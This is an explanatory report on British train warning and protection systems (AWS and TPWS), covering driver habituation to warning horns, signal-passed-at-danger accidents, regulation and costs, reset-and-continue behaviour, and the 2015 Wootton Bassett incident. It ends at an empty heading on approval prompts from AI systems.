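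The scenario that they work through in detail involves no fault, no fog and no fatigue.

1. The speed limit rises in steps to 90 mph, faster than the trains on this route can accelerate. The driver has reached only 60.
2. He comes to a signal that rarely shows caution. Today it does. The horn sounds, he cancels it, and the sunflower turns black and yellow.
3. Shortly afterwards he reaches the magnets for a permanent drop in the speed limit. The horn sounds again and he cancels again. He doesn't need to slow down, because his train never gets near 90 mph here. He has done the same on every previous trip.
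4. The sunflower is still black and yellow. It now stands for an unusual caution that requires him to brake and a familiar speed restriction that requires nothing.
5. The next signal is red. If he connects the sunflower with the speed restriction, he will not brake in time.

McLeod and colleagues identify six factors that could be active between the last horn and the point where braking becomes too late. The second horn is the harmful one, because on an ordinary day a horn here means the speed restriction and the right response is to do nothing. The driver's experience of the route, which normally protects him, therefore leads him to the wrong response.

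These trains don't need the magnets for the speed restriction, which are there because the official limit drops far enough to require them. McLeod and colleagues suggest lowering the 90 mph limit to a speed that trains can reach, which would remove the drop and the horn. Another option is to hold the signal at the restriction at a more restrictive aspect until the train has slowed. For emergency restrictions, they suggest sometimes choosing a different speed from the one at which trains already run under single yellows, so that the driver has to act after cancelling the warning. Most of their advice is to avoid horns that need no action and to make sure that each horn refers to one thing.

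Other scenarios cover different confusions. In one, a driver brakes properly for a temporary speed restriction but not hard enough for a red signal before it. In another, he reads a signal on the wrong line and wrongly decides that the warning horn is faulty, much as the driver at Norton Fitzwarren seems to have done in 1940. In a third, he meets a confusing set of temporary restrictions, and the warnings come so fast that he cancels them only to keep the brakes off. He does this knowingly, so it would be wrong to call it a reflex.

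One scenario closely resembles the Ladbroke Grove crash. The driver is on a line that trains use in both directions, something interrupts his view of the signals, he expects a particular aspect, and AWS gives the same warning for caution and danger.

### Habit and its rivals

At least five explanations could account for a driver cancelling a warning and then passing a red signal. The equipment records much the same thing in each case, but the explanations call for different remedies, and some of those remedies would not help in the other cases.

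| Explanation | What goes wrong | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | The driver presses without taking in the horn | Gatwick Express driver at Purley, 1984, on his own account | fewer horns; a brake that the button cannot cancel |
| Wrong expectation | He sees the caution but assumes that the next signal will clear | second Purley driver, 1986; perhaps Watford, 1996 | a brake that the button cannot cancel |
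| Ambiguous reference | He thinks that the horn was for something else | the 90 mph scenario | a separate sound for speed restrictions |
| Distraction | He takes in the warning, then loses it before he needs to brake | scenario with the guard calling during a run of horns | a lasting display of the signal's colour |
| Misreading | He sees the signal but gets its colour or its line wrong | Ladbroke Grove, on Cullen's account | a clearer signal; a separate sound for red |

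Habit alone cannot explain much, because drivers cancel horns without thought nearly everywhere, while SPADs cluster at particular signals. If habit were enough to cause an overrun, SPADs would be spread across signals roughly in proportion to how often trains approach them at red. Eight at SN109 in about six years need a local explanation, and that signal had several. Hodder's inexperience also suggests a local cause. He had been pressing the button for months at most, including his training, compared with 22 years for the driver at Purley, so a badly placed signal that he did not know well is a more natural explanation than a deeply ingrained habit.

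McLeod and colleagues would disagree with part of this. They conclude that no AWS site is inherently high or low in risk, provided that it meets the industry's standards, and that risk depends on the situation in which a driver meets the warning. That condition matters because a signal that drivers cannot read properly puts one driver after another in the same bad situation.

Their scenarios also favour the rival explanations. Expectations about the route and uncertainty over what a warning refers to each appear in 14 of the 20. Ambiguous warnings and warnings that need no action appear in 13 each, and distraction in seven. The factors closest to pure repetition appear far less often, with the quantity of warnings in three scenarios, multiple cancellations in two and monotony in one. These counts are limited evidence, because the researchers wrote the scenarios for a study of confusing warnings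 and then judged for themselves which factors applied. Drivers in a focus group are also more likely to describe a confusing speed restriction than one of the hundreds of horns they hear in a day and don't remember.

A driver's use of the power handle helps somewhat in telling the explanations apart. If he cancelled the warning without thinking about the signal, he should carry on with whatever he was doing. If he takes power between a yellow and a red, he may well believe that the line ahead is clear. Hodder took power after SN87, which fits Cullen's account. The Watford driver also accelerated, but this is weak evidence because he was leaving a speed restriction and would have accelerated anyway.

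Habit still matters, though. Drivers form wrong expectations and misread signals in any system, and the horn is meant to make them look again. It can do that only if it interrupts them for long enough to raise a doubt, and a driver whose hand is on the button before the horn starts isn't interrupted. On this view, habit explains why the warning didn't correct the driver, while the rival explanations cover why he was wrong about the signal in the first place. Most of the known cases seem to need both kinds of explanation.

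The proposed extra magnets before multi-SPAD signals would have given Hodder another horn before SN109, identical to the others. He might have taken it as a sign that something was unusual, but nothing in his response to the horns at SN87 and SN109 suggests that he would have.

McLeod and colleagues' method can combine several factors only by counting them, and they say it needs further validation before anyone relies on its predictions. They think it may work better for investigating a SPAD that has already happened, so that investigators can give a better explanation than "driver inattention". That seems right, and investigators also need a better explanation than "disregard", the word the inspectors used at Watford.

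### Later work, to 2025

Later researchers have mostly moved from AWS to cab warnings in general. From September 2019 to May 2022, the US Federal Railroad Administration funded a pilot study in which KEA Technologies used a rail simulator to test whether locomotive engineers (train drivers) can become habituated to auditory alerts. The agency defined habituation as becoming less responsive to an alarm. By that definition, the driver in the AWS recorder sample was not habituated, because he responded to every horn, usually ahead of time. A researcher who measured only missed or slow responses would have found no problem. To detect automatic cancellation, a study has to measure what the driver knows or does after cancelling the warning.

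Accident investigators still raise the problem. In *Automatic warning system alert limitations*, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported that AWS on Queensland Rail's trains gave drivers the same sound and visual indication for every restrictive signal, including red. The bureau concluded that this, together with the potential for habituation, made AWS less effective at preventing SPADs and left the railway relying heavily on rules and procedures, which it regards as a fundamentally limited defence. The bureau cited a potential for habituation, not a measured rate, so its finding does not establish how often drivers cancel by habit. Queensland Rail replied in April 2025 that it was progressively introducing the European Train Control System, which supervises a train's speed continuously.

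Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud (2021) reviewed the research for Transport Canada, the federal transport department, in *Literature Review on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems*. They treat automatic responding, mode confusion, distraction and over-reliance as separate problems, which is a better starting point than grouping them all as inattention. They trace most of the harmful effects to workload that is either too low, which makes drivers bored and complacent, or too high, which makes them confused and exhausted. AWS can produce both conditions in one shift, first on an empty line at night and then in a queue of trains at the morning peak.

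They also sort cab warnings into three generations. The earliest systems only warn. The second generation, which includes AWS, requires an acknowledgement and brakes the train if none comes. The most recent also monitors speed. To address the second generation's weakness, they recommend that automatic braking be triggered by the unsafe situation itself rather than by the driver's failure to acknowledge a warning. Hodder acknowledged his warning, but a brake designed on this principle would still have responded to his train passing a red signal.

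## The Train Protection and Warning System, designed to brake without asking the driver

Britain was already preparing to install the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) when Hodder passed SN109. TPWS stops a train that passes a red signal, or approaches one too fast, whatever the driver has acknowledged. Trials began in 1997, and nine weeks before the Ladbroke Grove crash a minister signed the law that made such equipment compulsory. The crash sped up the programme.

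### The price of a prevented death

ATP supervises a train's speed throughout its journey. In 1994 British Rail decided not to fit it across the existing network. The Department for Transport initiated the decision and the Railway Inspectorate agreed to it, according to *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), a draft plan by an industry committee called the Train Protection Strategy Group. The objection was that preventing a death with ATP would cost far more than the railway normally spent to save a life. Railtrack, Network Rail's predecessor, then looked for a cheaper way to deal with SPADs and developed TPWS.

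The test divides the cost of the equipment by the number of deaths it should prevent, and compares the result with what the railway is prepared to pay to prevent a death. The number of deaths is hard to estimate, as TPWS shows. The system cost about £560 million, although Railway Gazette had reported in 1999 that it was expected to cost at least £200 million. One forecast from 2000 was that an ideal protection system would save 63 lives over thirty years. If TPWS saved two-thirds of those, each would have cost about £13 million. But accidents that ATP could have prevented killed 304 people between 1967 and 1999, and at that rate the same calculation gives about £3 million per life.

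In 2015 the industry valued preventing a death at £1.8 million, so TPWS looks expensive on either estimate. However, this calculation leaves out injuries, damage and the effect of a major crash on public confidence. Averages are also a poor guide to accidents that are rare and sometimes very large. Ladbroke Grove alone killed about half as many people as the forecast allowed for in thirty years.

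### The 1999 Regulations

John Prescott signed *The Railway Safety Regulations 1999* (1999) on 30 July that year. They forbid anyone to run a train on most passenger railways unless a "train protection system" is in service on both the train and the line. Until 1 January 2004, an approved programme for installing one was enough.

The definition of a train protection system has two levels. The railway must install ATP where that is reasonably practicable. Elsewhere, the minimum is equipment that brakes a train if it passes certain red signals without authority or approaches certain places too fast. The Health and Safety Executive expected TPWS to meet that minimum in its original guidance, *Train protection systems and Mark I rolling stock*.

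In British safety law, "reasonably practicable" means that a company must take a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, according to *Train Protection Systems* (2024), the current guidance from the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road. The Regulations therefore made TPWS compulsory but left ATP subject to much the same cost argument that had defeated it in 1994.

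The minimum requires TPWS at signals where a train passing a red could hit an oncoming, crossing or converging train. A signal that guards only against running into the back of a train travelling the same way on the same track doesn't need it. The minimum also covers the approaches to buffer stops at passenger platforms, and to speed restrictions as sharp as those that already needed an AWS magnet.

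### Complete protection later, or most of it soon

After Ladbroke Grove, Prescott asked Sir David Davies, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, to recommend a national strategy, and Davies reported in February 2000. Professor Uff and Lord Cullen then chaired a joint inquiry into train protection. It held hearings in September and October 2000, according to The National Archives, and reported on 29 March 2001.

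ATP would protect trains better than TPWS. In the inquiry's working figures, ATP would prevent 98% of the relevant accidents and basic TPWS about 70%. An enhanced version of TPWS for faster trains would raise that to only about 75%. Uff and Cullen were also concerned that TPWS was least effective where the risk was greatest, on high-speed trains with relatively weak brakes.

The argument for TPWS was partly about time. Davies thought the long-term answer was the European Train Control System, a form of ATP. But he concluded that TPWS was the best choice for the next 10 to 15 years, even leaving cost aside, presumably because the railway could have it working much sooner. Suppose that TPWS prevents 70% of accidents from 2004 and ATP prevents 98% from 2014. If the railway could have only one of them, ATP would not match the total number of accidents prevented by TPWS until 2039.

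The railway could also install TPWS first and ATP later, as the inquiry recommended. According to a minister's answer in Hansard, the inquiry endorsed the plan to fit TPWS by the end of 2003. Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reports that it also called for regulations requiring full ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h (100 mph).

But installing TPWS weakened the case for ATP. By the inquiry's percentages, ATP's added benefit was now limited to the accidents that TPWS missed, which accounted for about 18 of the 63 deaths in the thirty-year forecast. By 2015 the Train Protection Strategy Group put the risk that TPWS could still influence at 0.66 "fatalities and weighted injuries" a year, a measure that counts each injury as a fraction of a death. It estimated that removing all of that risk for 25 years would justify spending about £40 million up front.

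Uff and Cullen had described the original aim of TPWS as a "quick and cheap stop-gap solution". The group expected it to remain in use for another 25 to 35 years, and the Office of Rail and Road still treated it as the legal minimum in 2024.

Cullen accepted the economic argument in one case. ATP was on trial on the route through Ladbroke Grove, but Thames Trains decided in 1998 not to fit it to its trains. Railway Gazette reported that Cullen found this decision "reasonable".

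### A stopwatch in the track

TPWS uses pairs of flat wire loops, each a metre long, in the middle of the track. They transmit by radio to a receiver under the train, but only while the signal is red. Each pair has an arming loop followed by a trigger loop.

At the signal itself, the two loops lie end to end and form a train stop. If a train detects the trigger loop while still detecting the arming loop, the brakes go on at any speed. A train stop can act only once the train has reached the red signal, so many signals also have a speed trap further back. There the loops lie some distance apart, and the equipment measures how quickly the train gets from one to the other.

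*Train Protection & Warning System (TPWS)*, a page on an enthusiast's signalling website, gives the settings for a typical speed trap. The loops are 20 metres apart. When a passenger train reaches the arming loop, an onboard timer runs for 974 milliseconds. If the train reaches the trigger loop before the time is up, it has averaged more than 20.5 metres per second (46 mph), and the system applies the brakes.

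| Speed over the loops | Time to cover 20 m | When the train reaches the trigger loop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 1.12 s | timer has finished | no braking |
| 45 mph | 0.99 s | timer has just finished | no braking |
| 50 mph | 0.89 s | timer is still running | emergency brake |
| 75 mph | 0.60 s | timer is still running | emergency brake |

Engineers set the speed limit at each location by choosing the distance between the loops. Freight trains brake less well, so their timer runs for 1,218 milliseconds, which lowers the limit at the same loops to about 36.5 mph.

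TPWS works without tracking the train's location or its distance from the signal. This keeps the equipment simple, but it means that TPWS checks speed only at the loops. A driver can pass the speed trap at 40 mph and then accelerate towards the red signal, and TPWS will not brake the train until it reaches the train stop.

### What the button can no longer do

When TPWS intervenes, it applies the emergency brakes and flashes a light on a panel in the cab. The driver acknowledges this with the same button that cancels the AWS horn, and the light then stays on steadily. The brakes release only when the driver has pressed the button and 60 seconds have passed since the intervention began. At the emergency braking rate the designers assumed, a train takes about 48 seconds to stop from 125 mph, so it should be stationary before the brakes release.

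A driver can prevent AWS from applying the brakes by pressing the button in time. But even if the driver cancels the horn at the double yellow, the single yellow and the red, the TPWS train stop at a fitted signal will still brake the train. TPWS responds to the train's position and speed, whether or not the driver understood the warnings.

When the signaller authorises a driver to pass a red signal, the driver presses a separate override button. This disables the train stop for 20 seconds on a passenger train or 60 on a freight train, or until the train passes one fitted signal. The button does not affect the speed trap. The rules require the signaller's authority, but the button works without it. Isolating the equipment also removes the protection. The Health and Safety Executive wanted any isolation control to be away from the driving controls and guarded against casual use.

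AWS stayed in the cab alongside TPWS. On an ordinary trip under caution signals, TPWS does nothing, and a driver hears as many horns as before and presses the same button as often. TPWS was meant to stop a cancelled warning from ending in a collision. It gives drivers no new reason to listen to the horn, and it did not stop them from cancelling warnings automatically.

TPWS at SN109 would almost certainly have prevented the crash. Hodder reached the signal at about 40 mph, too slow to trigger a 46 mph speed trap, so the train stop would have had to brake his train. From that speed, a train needs about 136 metres to stop at the emergency braking rate that the designers assumed, or about 213 metres at the gentler rate used earlier for AWS. The trains met several hundred metres beyond the signal.

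### Where the protection runs out

The designers assumed that a train's emergency brakes slow it at 12% of the acceleration due to gravity, or about 1.18 metres per second every second. They also assumed about 180 metres of clear track beyond the signal, called the overlap. The table applies those assumptions to a speed trap 450 metres before the signal, the furthest that the standard arrangement allows. It leaves out the short delay before the brakes take full effect.

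| Speed at the trap | Distance to stop | Speed at the red signal | Speed at the end of the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 306 m | already stopped | already stopped |
| 75 mph | 478 m | 18 mph | already stopped |
| 100 mph | 849 m | 69 mph | 51 mph |
| 125 mph | 1,326 m | 102 mph | 91 mph |

Basic TPWS therefore works up to about 75 mph, the limit the industry gives. The Southall express ran through its caution signals at about 125 mph. At that speed, basic TPWS would have made a collision less severe but would not have come close to preventing one.

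The enhanced version, TPWS+, adds a second speed trap, originally 750 metres from the signal and set to 65 mph. This raises the limit to between 100 and 105 mph, but the railway fitted it at only about 100 of the highest-risk sites.

Some trains also have weaker brakes than the design assumes. If a train's emergency brakes slow it at only 9% of gravity, the limit for basic TPWS drops from 75 mph to about 65. The Train Protection Strategy Group considered redesigning the system around such trains, at £20,000 for each existing signal, and found that the benefits would be about a tenth of the cost. It kept the national standard unchanged, though it expected changes to be worthwhile at some signals. Slippery rails have the same effect as weak brakes, and TPWS cannot correct for them.

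The accidents at Watford and Purley show how much these details matter. At Watford, the driver braked from 68 mph, passed the red signal at 45 mph and stopped 203 metres beyond it. At that rate, he must have started braking about 260 metres before the signal. A speed trap 450 metres before the signal would have started the same braking sooner, stopping the train about 15 metres past the red, well within the short 148-metre overlap.

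The outcome at Purley is less certain. British Rail's figure of 990 metres to stop from 80 mph implies much weaker braking than TPWS was designed for. With that braking, a speed trap 450 metres before the signal would have stopped the train between 110 and 310 metres past it, at the driver's estimated speed of 60 to 70 mph. An overlap of 180 metres would have been enough at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

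Most signals have no TPWS. The original plan was to fit about 20%, but the railway fitted around 13,000, or 42%. Those without it include 17,000 to 18,000 plain-line signals, which mainly protect the back of the train in front. A 1997 study found that fitting the right 15 to 18% of signals would remove 90% of the risk, so the later additions can have removed comparatively little risk. Uff and Cullen would have preferred to choose signals by risk instead of fitting every junction signal.

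Unlike AWS, TPWS does not default to a warning when it fails. If a loop loses power, the train detects nothing and the brakes stay off, which is a wrong-side failure. The signalling equipment normally detects this fault and holds the previous signal at red, but it cannot detect that a working loop has moved out of place.

The system can also brake a train that is not in danger. The first speed traps at buffer stops sometimes did this to trains that were going too slowly, because a train could take so long to cross the arming loop that the timer finished and started again, and the train then reached the trigger loop during the second count. Smaller loops fixed the fault. At speed restrictions, unnecessary interventions fell from 59 a month in 2004 and 2005 to 36 a month in the two years to October 2014. The group attributes the fall to drivers learning where the traps were and changing how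 they drove.

### What changed after 2003

The most direct evidence comes from trains that passed a red signal where TPWS should have acted. There were 1,770 such cases between January 2002 and April 2013, and the equipment failed to work properly in five. In two of those five, somebody had already isolated it because of a fault.

In many of the 1,770 cases the driver was already braking, so TPWS prevented fewer accidents than that. By the end of 2014 the industry had counted 929 SPADs in which TPWS stopped a train without any action by the driver. Most of those would have ended harmlessly anyway. Between 1985 and 1992, only about 1% of SPADs led to injury or death, and at that rate about nine of the 929 would have done so. The true figure is probably higher, because the drivers of these trains had not braked and the railway had chosen these signals for their danger.

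The industry also estimates "SPAD risk", based on how far each train overran, how likely it was to reach a point of collision, and how bad the collision would have been. By June 2009 this had fallen to 11.8% of its level in March 2001. The Train Protection Strategy Group attributes the fall to TPWS, an industry-wide campaign to reduce SPADs, and the withdrawal of Mark 1 coaches, an old design that the 1999 Regulations also banned. It does not say how much each contributed.

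The number of SPADs fell by about half, from 568 in the year to March 2000 to 277 in the year to June 2009. If the risk fell to about an eighth while the number halved, the average SPAD became roughly a quarter as dangerous.

TPWS and the new coaches probably explain most of that second change. A train stop cannot prevent a SPAD, because it acts only when the train is already at the red, but it can shorten the overrun. The fall in the number of SPADs is probably due more to driver training, better management and work on badly placed signals. Annual SPADs had already dropped from 953 to 568 before TPWS was in general use. But TPWS may also have prevented some SPADs, because a speed trap can stop a train before the signal, and drivers who know about the traps may approach more slowly.

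The later figures also suggest that equipment only partly explains the fall in risk. SPAD risk in December 2009 was 53% of its September 2006 level. Each figure covers the two years before its date, so nearly all of the period came after the main TPWS programme had finished and the last deadline for Mark 1 coaches had passed. Some of this fall may be due to TPWS+, and some to chance, because a few serious SPADs can move the total. By December 2014 risk was at 61% of the September 2006 level, so the rapid improvement had ended.

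Drivers still missed red signals after TPWS was introduced. From 2005 to 2014, TPWS stopped a train that had passed a red signal, without any action by the driver, about once every five days. Some of those trains had started from a platform against a red signal, with no caution signal before it. But where a train had passed a caution signal with AWS working, the driver must have cancelled the horn, as drivers had done before TPWS existed.

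## Resetting and isolating safety equipment after Southall

On a train with TPWS, a driver can no longer press a button to keep the brakes off at a red signal fitted with the system. But the driver can release them once the train has stopped and drive on without telling anyone, and someone in the cab can still isolate the equipment. The railway has relied mainly on rules to prevent both.

### How far a train may run without AWS

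The rules in force in 1997 did not prevent an express from carrying passengers at full speed with its AWS isolated. Professor Uff's inquiry into the Southall crash recommended that the railway withdraw such a train from service unless something else protected it. The first revisions of the rules did not require this.

A separate Rule Book module on defective and isolated equipment, TW5, came into force in December 2003. Its second issue, RSSB's *GERT8000-TW5 Iss 2* (2004), clarified what staff had to do about defective AWS. A companion standard, RSSB's *GORT3437 Iss 4* (2004), required contingency plans for trains whose equipment failed.

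The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) describes the rules as they stood in 2015. A driver could not take a train into passenger service with AWS isolated, or with a broken seal on the isolating control. Once the train was in service, the driver could isolate AWS only if it had become defective or if the track layout made it inoperable. The driver then had to stop at once and contact the signaller, and could go on only under certain conditions.

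Since December 2018, the rules have let passengers stay on a train with defective AWS for up to 100 miles at up to 60 mph, according to RSSB's *Case Study* on the change. The previous speed limit was 40 mph. Freight trains may run at 50 mph. The driver also needs permission from the train's operator, which has to decide where to have the train repaired.

RSSB justified the higher speed by estimating that moving passengers from a defective train to another one was more dangerous than letting the train continue. It used national risk and incident data, and industry representatives reviewed the results in five workshops.

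This partly meets the inquiry's condition that something else should protect the train. At 60 mph, a train without AWS still gets the full benefit of the TPWS speed traps. It can also stop in about a quarter of the distance an express needs at 125 mph, so the driver depends less on an early warning. But RSSB set the same limits for trains with defective TPWS, and the justification for those trains is the lower speed and the comparison of risks.

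The current version of the module is RSSB's *GERT8000-TW5 Iss 14* (2025), in force since 6 December 2025. RSSB's summary lists AWS among the changed sections but mentions no new speed or distance, so the 2018 limits probably still apply. RSSB's *GERT8000 Issue Iss 40* (2026) lists the module as still current in June 2026. RSSB estimates in its *Defective on-train equipment standards update* that clearer instructions could save the industry more than £6 million over five years and improve safety.

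Drivers don't always follow the rules on reporting. *Contacting the Signaller* (Merrin, 2024), a notice to one operator's drivers, describes a few recent cases in which AWS and TPWS had become defective and the driver did not tell the signaller immediately. The signaller may need to route and signal the train differently, but may treat an unprotected train like any other until the driver calls.

### Reset and continue

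After TPWS stops a train, the driver must contact the signaller before moving. Some drivers have instead pressed the button, waited for the brakes to release and driven on, which the industry calls "reset and continue". By then the train may already have passed a red signal and be heading for whatever that signal was protecting.

A driver can easily mistake a TPWS stop for an AWS one. In both cases the emergency brakes come on by themselves, the driver presses the same button, and the brakes release after about a minute. On the original panel, a single flashing light identifies a TPWS stop. In one of the twenty scenarios that McLeod and colleagues wrote, a driver passes a red signal and TPWS brakes the train, but he does not notice the light. He assumes that AWS has applied the brakes for no reason, resets it and departs.

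A driver stopped by TPWS at a signal might also think that AWS braked the train because he cancelled its horn too late. At 40 mph, a train normally reaches the signal about ten seconds after crossing the AWS magnets, so he would have heard the horn shortly before the braking. He could recognise the mistake from the timing, because AWS would have braked within about three seconds of the horn, but he would have to notice the difference just after an unexpected emergency stop.

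This is a mode error, like those McLeod and colleagues found with the horn. But it does not fully explain why the driver sets off again, because the rules require him to stop and contact the signaller after an AWS brake application too. A driver who mistakes a TPWS stop for an AWS one and drives on has therefore both misjudged the cause and left out a call that he should have made either way.

By the end of 2014, TPWS had stopped the train without any action by the driver in 929 SPADs. In 41 of these, or about one in 23, the driver then reset TPWS and continued. A cluster of these events in the early years led the industry to review TPWS in 2004, according to the Train Protection Strategy Group.

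A driver was much more likely to undo a TPWS stop than TPWS was to fail to make one. TPWS failed five times in 1,770 SPADs, and only one of those failures was an undetected equipment fault. The others came from a wrongly removed fuse, a loss of power at the signal and the two earlier isolations.

Train crews can carry on after a brake application for reasons other than confusion. RAIB reports that near Doncaster on 2 October 2015, a fireman on a steam locomotive bypassed a TPWS brake application to save time, so a clearer panel would not have stopped him.

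### A panel with three lights

The remedy for confused drivers was to make the two kinds of stop look different. RSSB's *Development and evaluation of improvements to the TPWS* (2007) describes a prototype control unit tested in a simulator. Drivers correctly diagnosed 92% of brake applications with the prototype, compared with 65% with the existing equipment, which reduced errors by about three-quarters.

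These percentages do not directly measure a reduction in reset-and-continue events, because a driver who misdiagnoses the stop but calls the signaller does no harm. Drivers may also watch the panel more closely in a simulator than after an unexpected stop on an ordinary working day.

A further project, RSSB's *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research* (2009), developed panel options to help drivers distinguish TPWS brake applications from AWS ones. By February 2015 the industry standard for the equipment, GE/RT8075, specified a panel with three indicator lights. The Train Protection Strategy Group expected every new train that needed TPWS to have this panel.

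A better panel added very little to the cost of a new train, but an industry working group concluded that refitting old trains was not reasonably practicable. Each company decided for itself whether to refit, and those that did not relied on training and briefing. By 2015 the costs and risks had changed enough for the industry to reconsider refitting. Trains often stay in service for thirty years or more, so a change made only to new trains takes decades to reach every driver.

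The Train Protection Strategy Group also considered, but rejected, altering the TPWS timers on trains with weak brakes so that those trains would have to approach speed traps more slowly. Their drivers would have set off TPWS more often, at least at first, and the group thought they might lose faith in the system and reset and continue more often.

### Wootton Bassett, 7 March 2015

On 7 March 2015, the crew of a steam charter from Bristol to Southend switched off the train's protection equipment about a minute before they needed it. The locomotive, Tangmere, was built in 1947 but had modern AWS and TPWS. West Coast Railways operated the train and also employed the fireman in the Doncaster case. The driver had more than 50 years of railway experience.

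Signal SN45, which protects Wootton Bassett Junction in Wiltshire, was red so that a Swansea to London express could cross. The signal before it, SN43, showed a single yellow. An AWS magnet for a temporary speed restriction was shortly before SN43. The table follows RAIB's reconstruction from the train's data recorder and the crew's evidence.

| Place | Equipment | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet for the speed restriction, at 59 mph | horn, then automatic braking | driver cancelled after 4.1 seconds, about 1.4 seconds too late |
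| Magnet for SN43 | second horn | driver cancelled within 0.5 seconds |
| Just before SN43 | brakes released, after slowing the train by 8 mph | fireman had opened the AWS isolating cock |
| First speed trap for SN45, at 52 mph | no action, since the limit there was 65 mph | no braking |
| Second speed trap, at 53 mph | TPWS demanded the brakes, without effect | no braking |
| Roughly 225 m before SN45 | no further braking demand | driver saw the red and braked fully |
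| About 550 m beyond SN45 | train stopped across the junction | driver called the signaller |

The express had cleared the junction 44 seconds before the charter passed the red signal. Nobody was hurt.

The driver did not need to slow down for the speed restriction. Its limit was 85 mph, the charter train's maximum was 75, and he was doing 59. He cancelled the horn late probably because he had trouble hearing it and seeing the warning light. The cab was noisy, and he was driving with his head out of the side window because steam and condensation had obscured his windscreen.

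The second horn was for the yellow signal, SN43, which he never saw. He cancelled the warning almost instantly, but believed that there had been only one warning and that it was for the speed restriction. While he and the fireman were dealing with the brakes, he caught sight of the speed restriction board, which staff had wrongly placed between SN43 and its magnet. That probably helped to convince him that the horn was for the restriction.

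This is one of the clearest recorded cases of a driver cancelling a warning without taking it in. RAIB thought distraction and a heavy workload might explain it. That explanation is consistent with automatic cancellation, since a distracted driver can still press a button from habit. After the train stopped, the driver told the signaller that SN43 had been green, so Network Rail tested the signal, which was not faulty.

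### Why the crew opened the cock

The Rule Book required the driver to stop and call the signaller after AWS applied the brakes. He knew this and had answered questions about it correctly in his last rules test. But a heavy steam train takes time to get moving again, and he expected a stop to delay other trains. He indicated to the fireman that AWS had applied the brakes, and the fireman crossed the cab and opened the cock.

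Tangmere had two AWS cocks behind the driver's seat. Closing the shut-down cock turned off the AWS and TPWS indications and applied the brakes. Opening the isolating cock locked the brake valve so that neither system could operate it. The crew were meant to use the isolating cock together with the shut-down cock, for instance when another locomotive was hauling Tangmere. If they opened the isolating cock alone, the horn, sunflower and TPWS lights kept working, but neither AWS nor TPWS could brake the train.

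Neither man fully understood that opening the cock would disable TPWS as well as AWS. They were trying to release an unwanted brake application, and nothing on the panel showed that they had also removed the protection at the next red signal. RSSB's later argument for letting trains run at 60 mph with defective AWS depends on TPWS still working, so it would not apply to a train isolated in this way.

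With TPWS working, the charter would still have overrun SN45, but by about 420 metres instead of 550. Its brakes slowed it at 3.6% of the acceleration due to gravity, less than a third of the rate TPWS was designed around. RAIB calculated that the shorter overrun would have kept the charter clear of the line the express was using. But a train with brakes that only just met the minimum standard could have stopped in the express's path even with TPWS working.

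### A practice that nobody recorded

This was at least the third time that day that someone had opened the cock to release the brakes. Another driver had failed to cancel the horn in time during two low-speed movements around the depot in Bristol, and both times the crew had released the brakes the same way.

RAIB obtained recorder data for three earlier days on the main line and found that crews had bypassed AWS braking on two of them. The sample is small, and the operator didn't know why data from those days had been kept. Some witnesses denied that bypassing was accepted practice. Others gave estimates of how often it happened, ranging from almost every journey to two or three times in several years. RAIB concluded that bypassing had "almost certainly" become accepted among some of Tangmere's crews.

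Several safeguards should have exposed the practice:

- An examiner said that he had sealed the cock before the journey, but most of the crew members whom RAIB asked had never seen a seal on it. Nobody had recorded the numbers on the seals.
- Both drivers should have checked the seal before taking the train into service, but neither did.
- The recorder channel that monitored the cock had not worked since at least April 2014.
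- West Coast Railways did not routinely examine recorder data, and used it only after incidents.
- The company no longer sent a traction inspector (a senior driver who supervises the crew) on every steam train, as British Rail had.

The design of the cab encouraged the practice. The horn was hard to hear, so crews often missed it. Each missed horn risked a long delay, which crews could quickly avoid by using the cock. RAIB found that the operator had a weak safety culture, but a louder horn would also have given crews less reason to use the cock.

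The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) prosecuted the driver and West Coast Railways. ORR's *Prosecution Summary* (2016) identifies significant failings in the company's management, including a lack of procedures, training and monitoring to stop staff from deliberately misusing TPWS. It gives the overrun as almost 700 metres. In June 2016 the court fined the company £200,000 and gave the driver a four-month suspended prison sentence.

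ORR had also banned the company from the main line that February because of continuing safety concerns, and lifted the ban in late March, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *RAIB demands West Coast Railway safety review after Wootton Bassett SPAD* (2016). RAIB made five recommendations, including a review of the company's safety management and culture. ORR reported in an October letter that the fifth had been implemented (Stewart, *RAIB Report*, 2019).

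### What the counts leave out

SPADs reached their lowest recorded annual total, 238, in the year to September 2012. By the end of 2014 the total was back up to 291, or 0.82 per million train miles, still below the rate of 1.10 ten years earlier. TPWS was also stopping trains after SPADs more often, about once every three and a half days in the latest figures at the time, compared with once every five days over the previous decade. These totals are more than ten years old and are weak evidence of the number of SPADs in 2026.

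Counts of resets and isolations are less reliable than counts of SPADs. A train that passes a red signal normally leaves evidence in the signalling system, whereas an improper isolation may leave evidence only on the train. At Wootton Bassett, neither the seal nor the recorder reliably showed when crews had used the cock. Investigators learned how common the practice was because one of the trains involved passed a red signal.

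The Train Protection Strategy Group's risk estimate allowed for a 2% chance that TPWS would fail when needed, whether through equipment faults, resets or incorrect isolations. Resets alone exceeded 4%, with 41 after 929 stops. The later rate may have been lower, but the group acknowledged that it had assumed the industry had solved the problem of reset and continue.

### How far the European Train Control System has replaced AWS and TPWS

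The European Train Control System (ETCS), a form of ATP, enforces the permitted speed and shows it in the cab, so the driver does not have to remember what the last horn was for. The Cambrian lines in Wales have used ETCS since 2011, and in 2025 the commuter line into Moorgate, in London, began using it to run without lineside signals.

Most of the network still uses AWS and TPWS. In their 2001 report, Uff and Cullen expected ETCS to take over within about ten years. By 2015 the Department for Transport had said that some routes would never get it.

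Because of the changeover, some drivers will also work with both systems. A train running normally under ETCS does not respond to TPWS loops, but does so again if it has to fall back on the older equipment. In 2015 RSSB was planning research into how moving between the two kinds of signalling affects drivers.

ETCS can fail too, and staff then have to decide whether the train may continue without it. The current module on defective and isolated equipment already has a section on what they must do.

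## How people answer approval and stop prompts from AI systems

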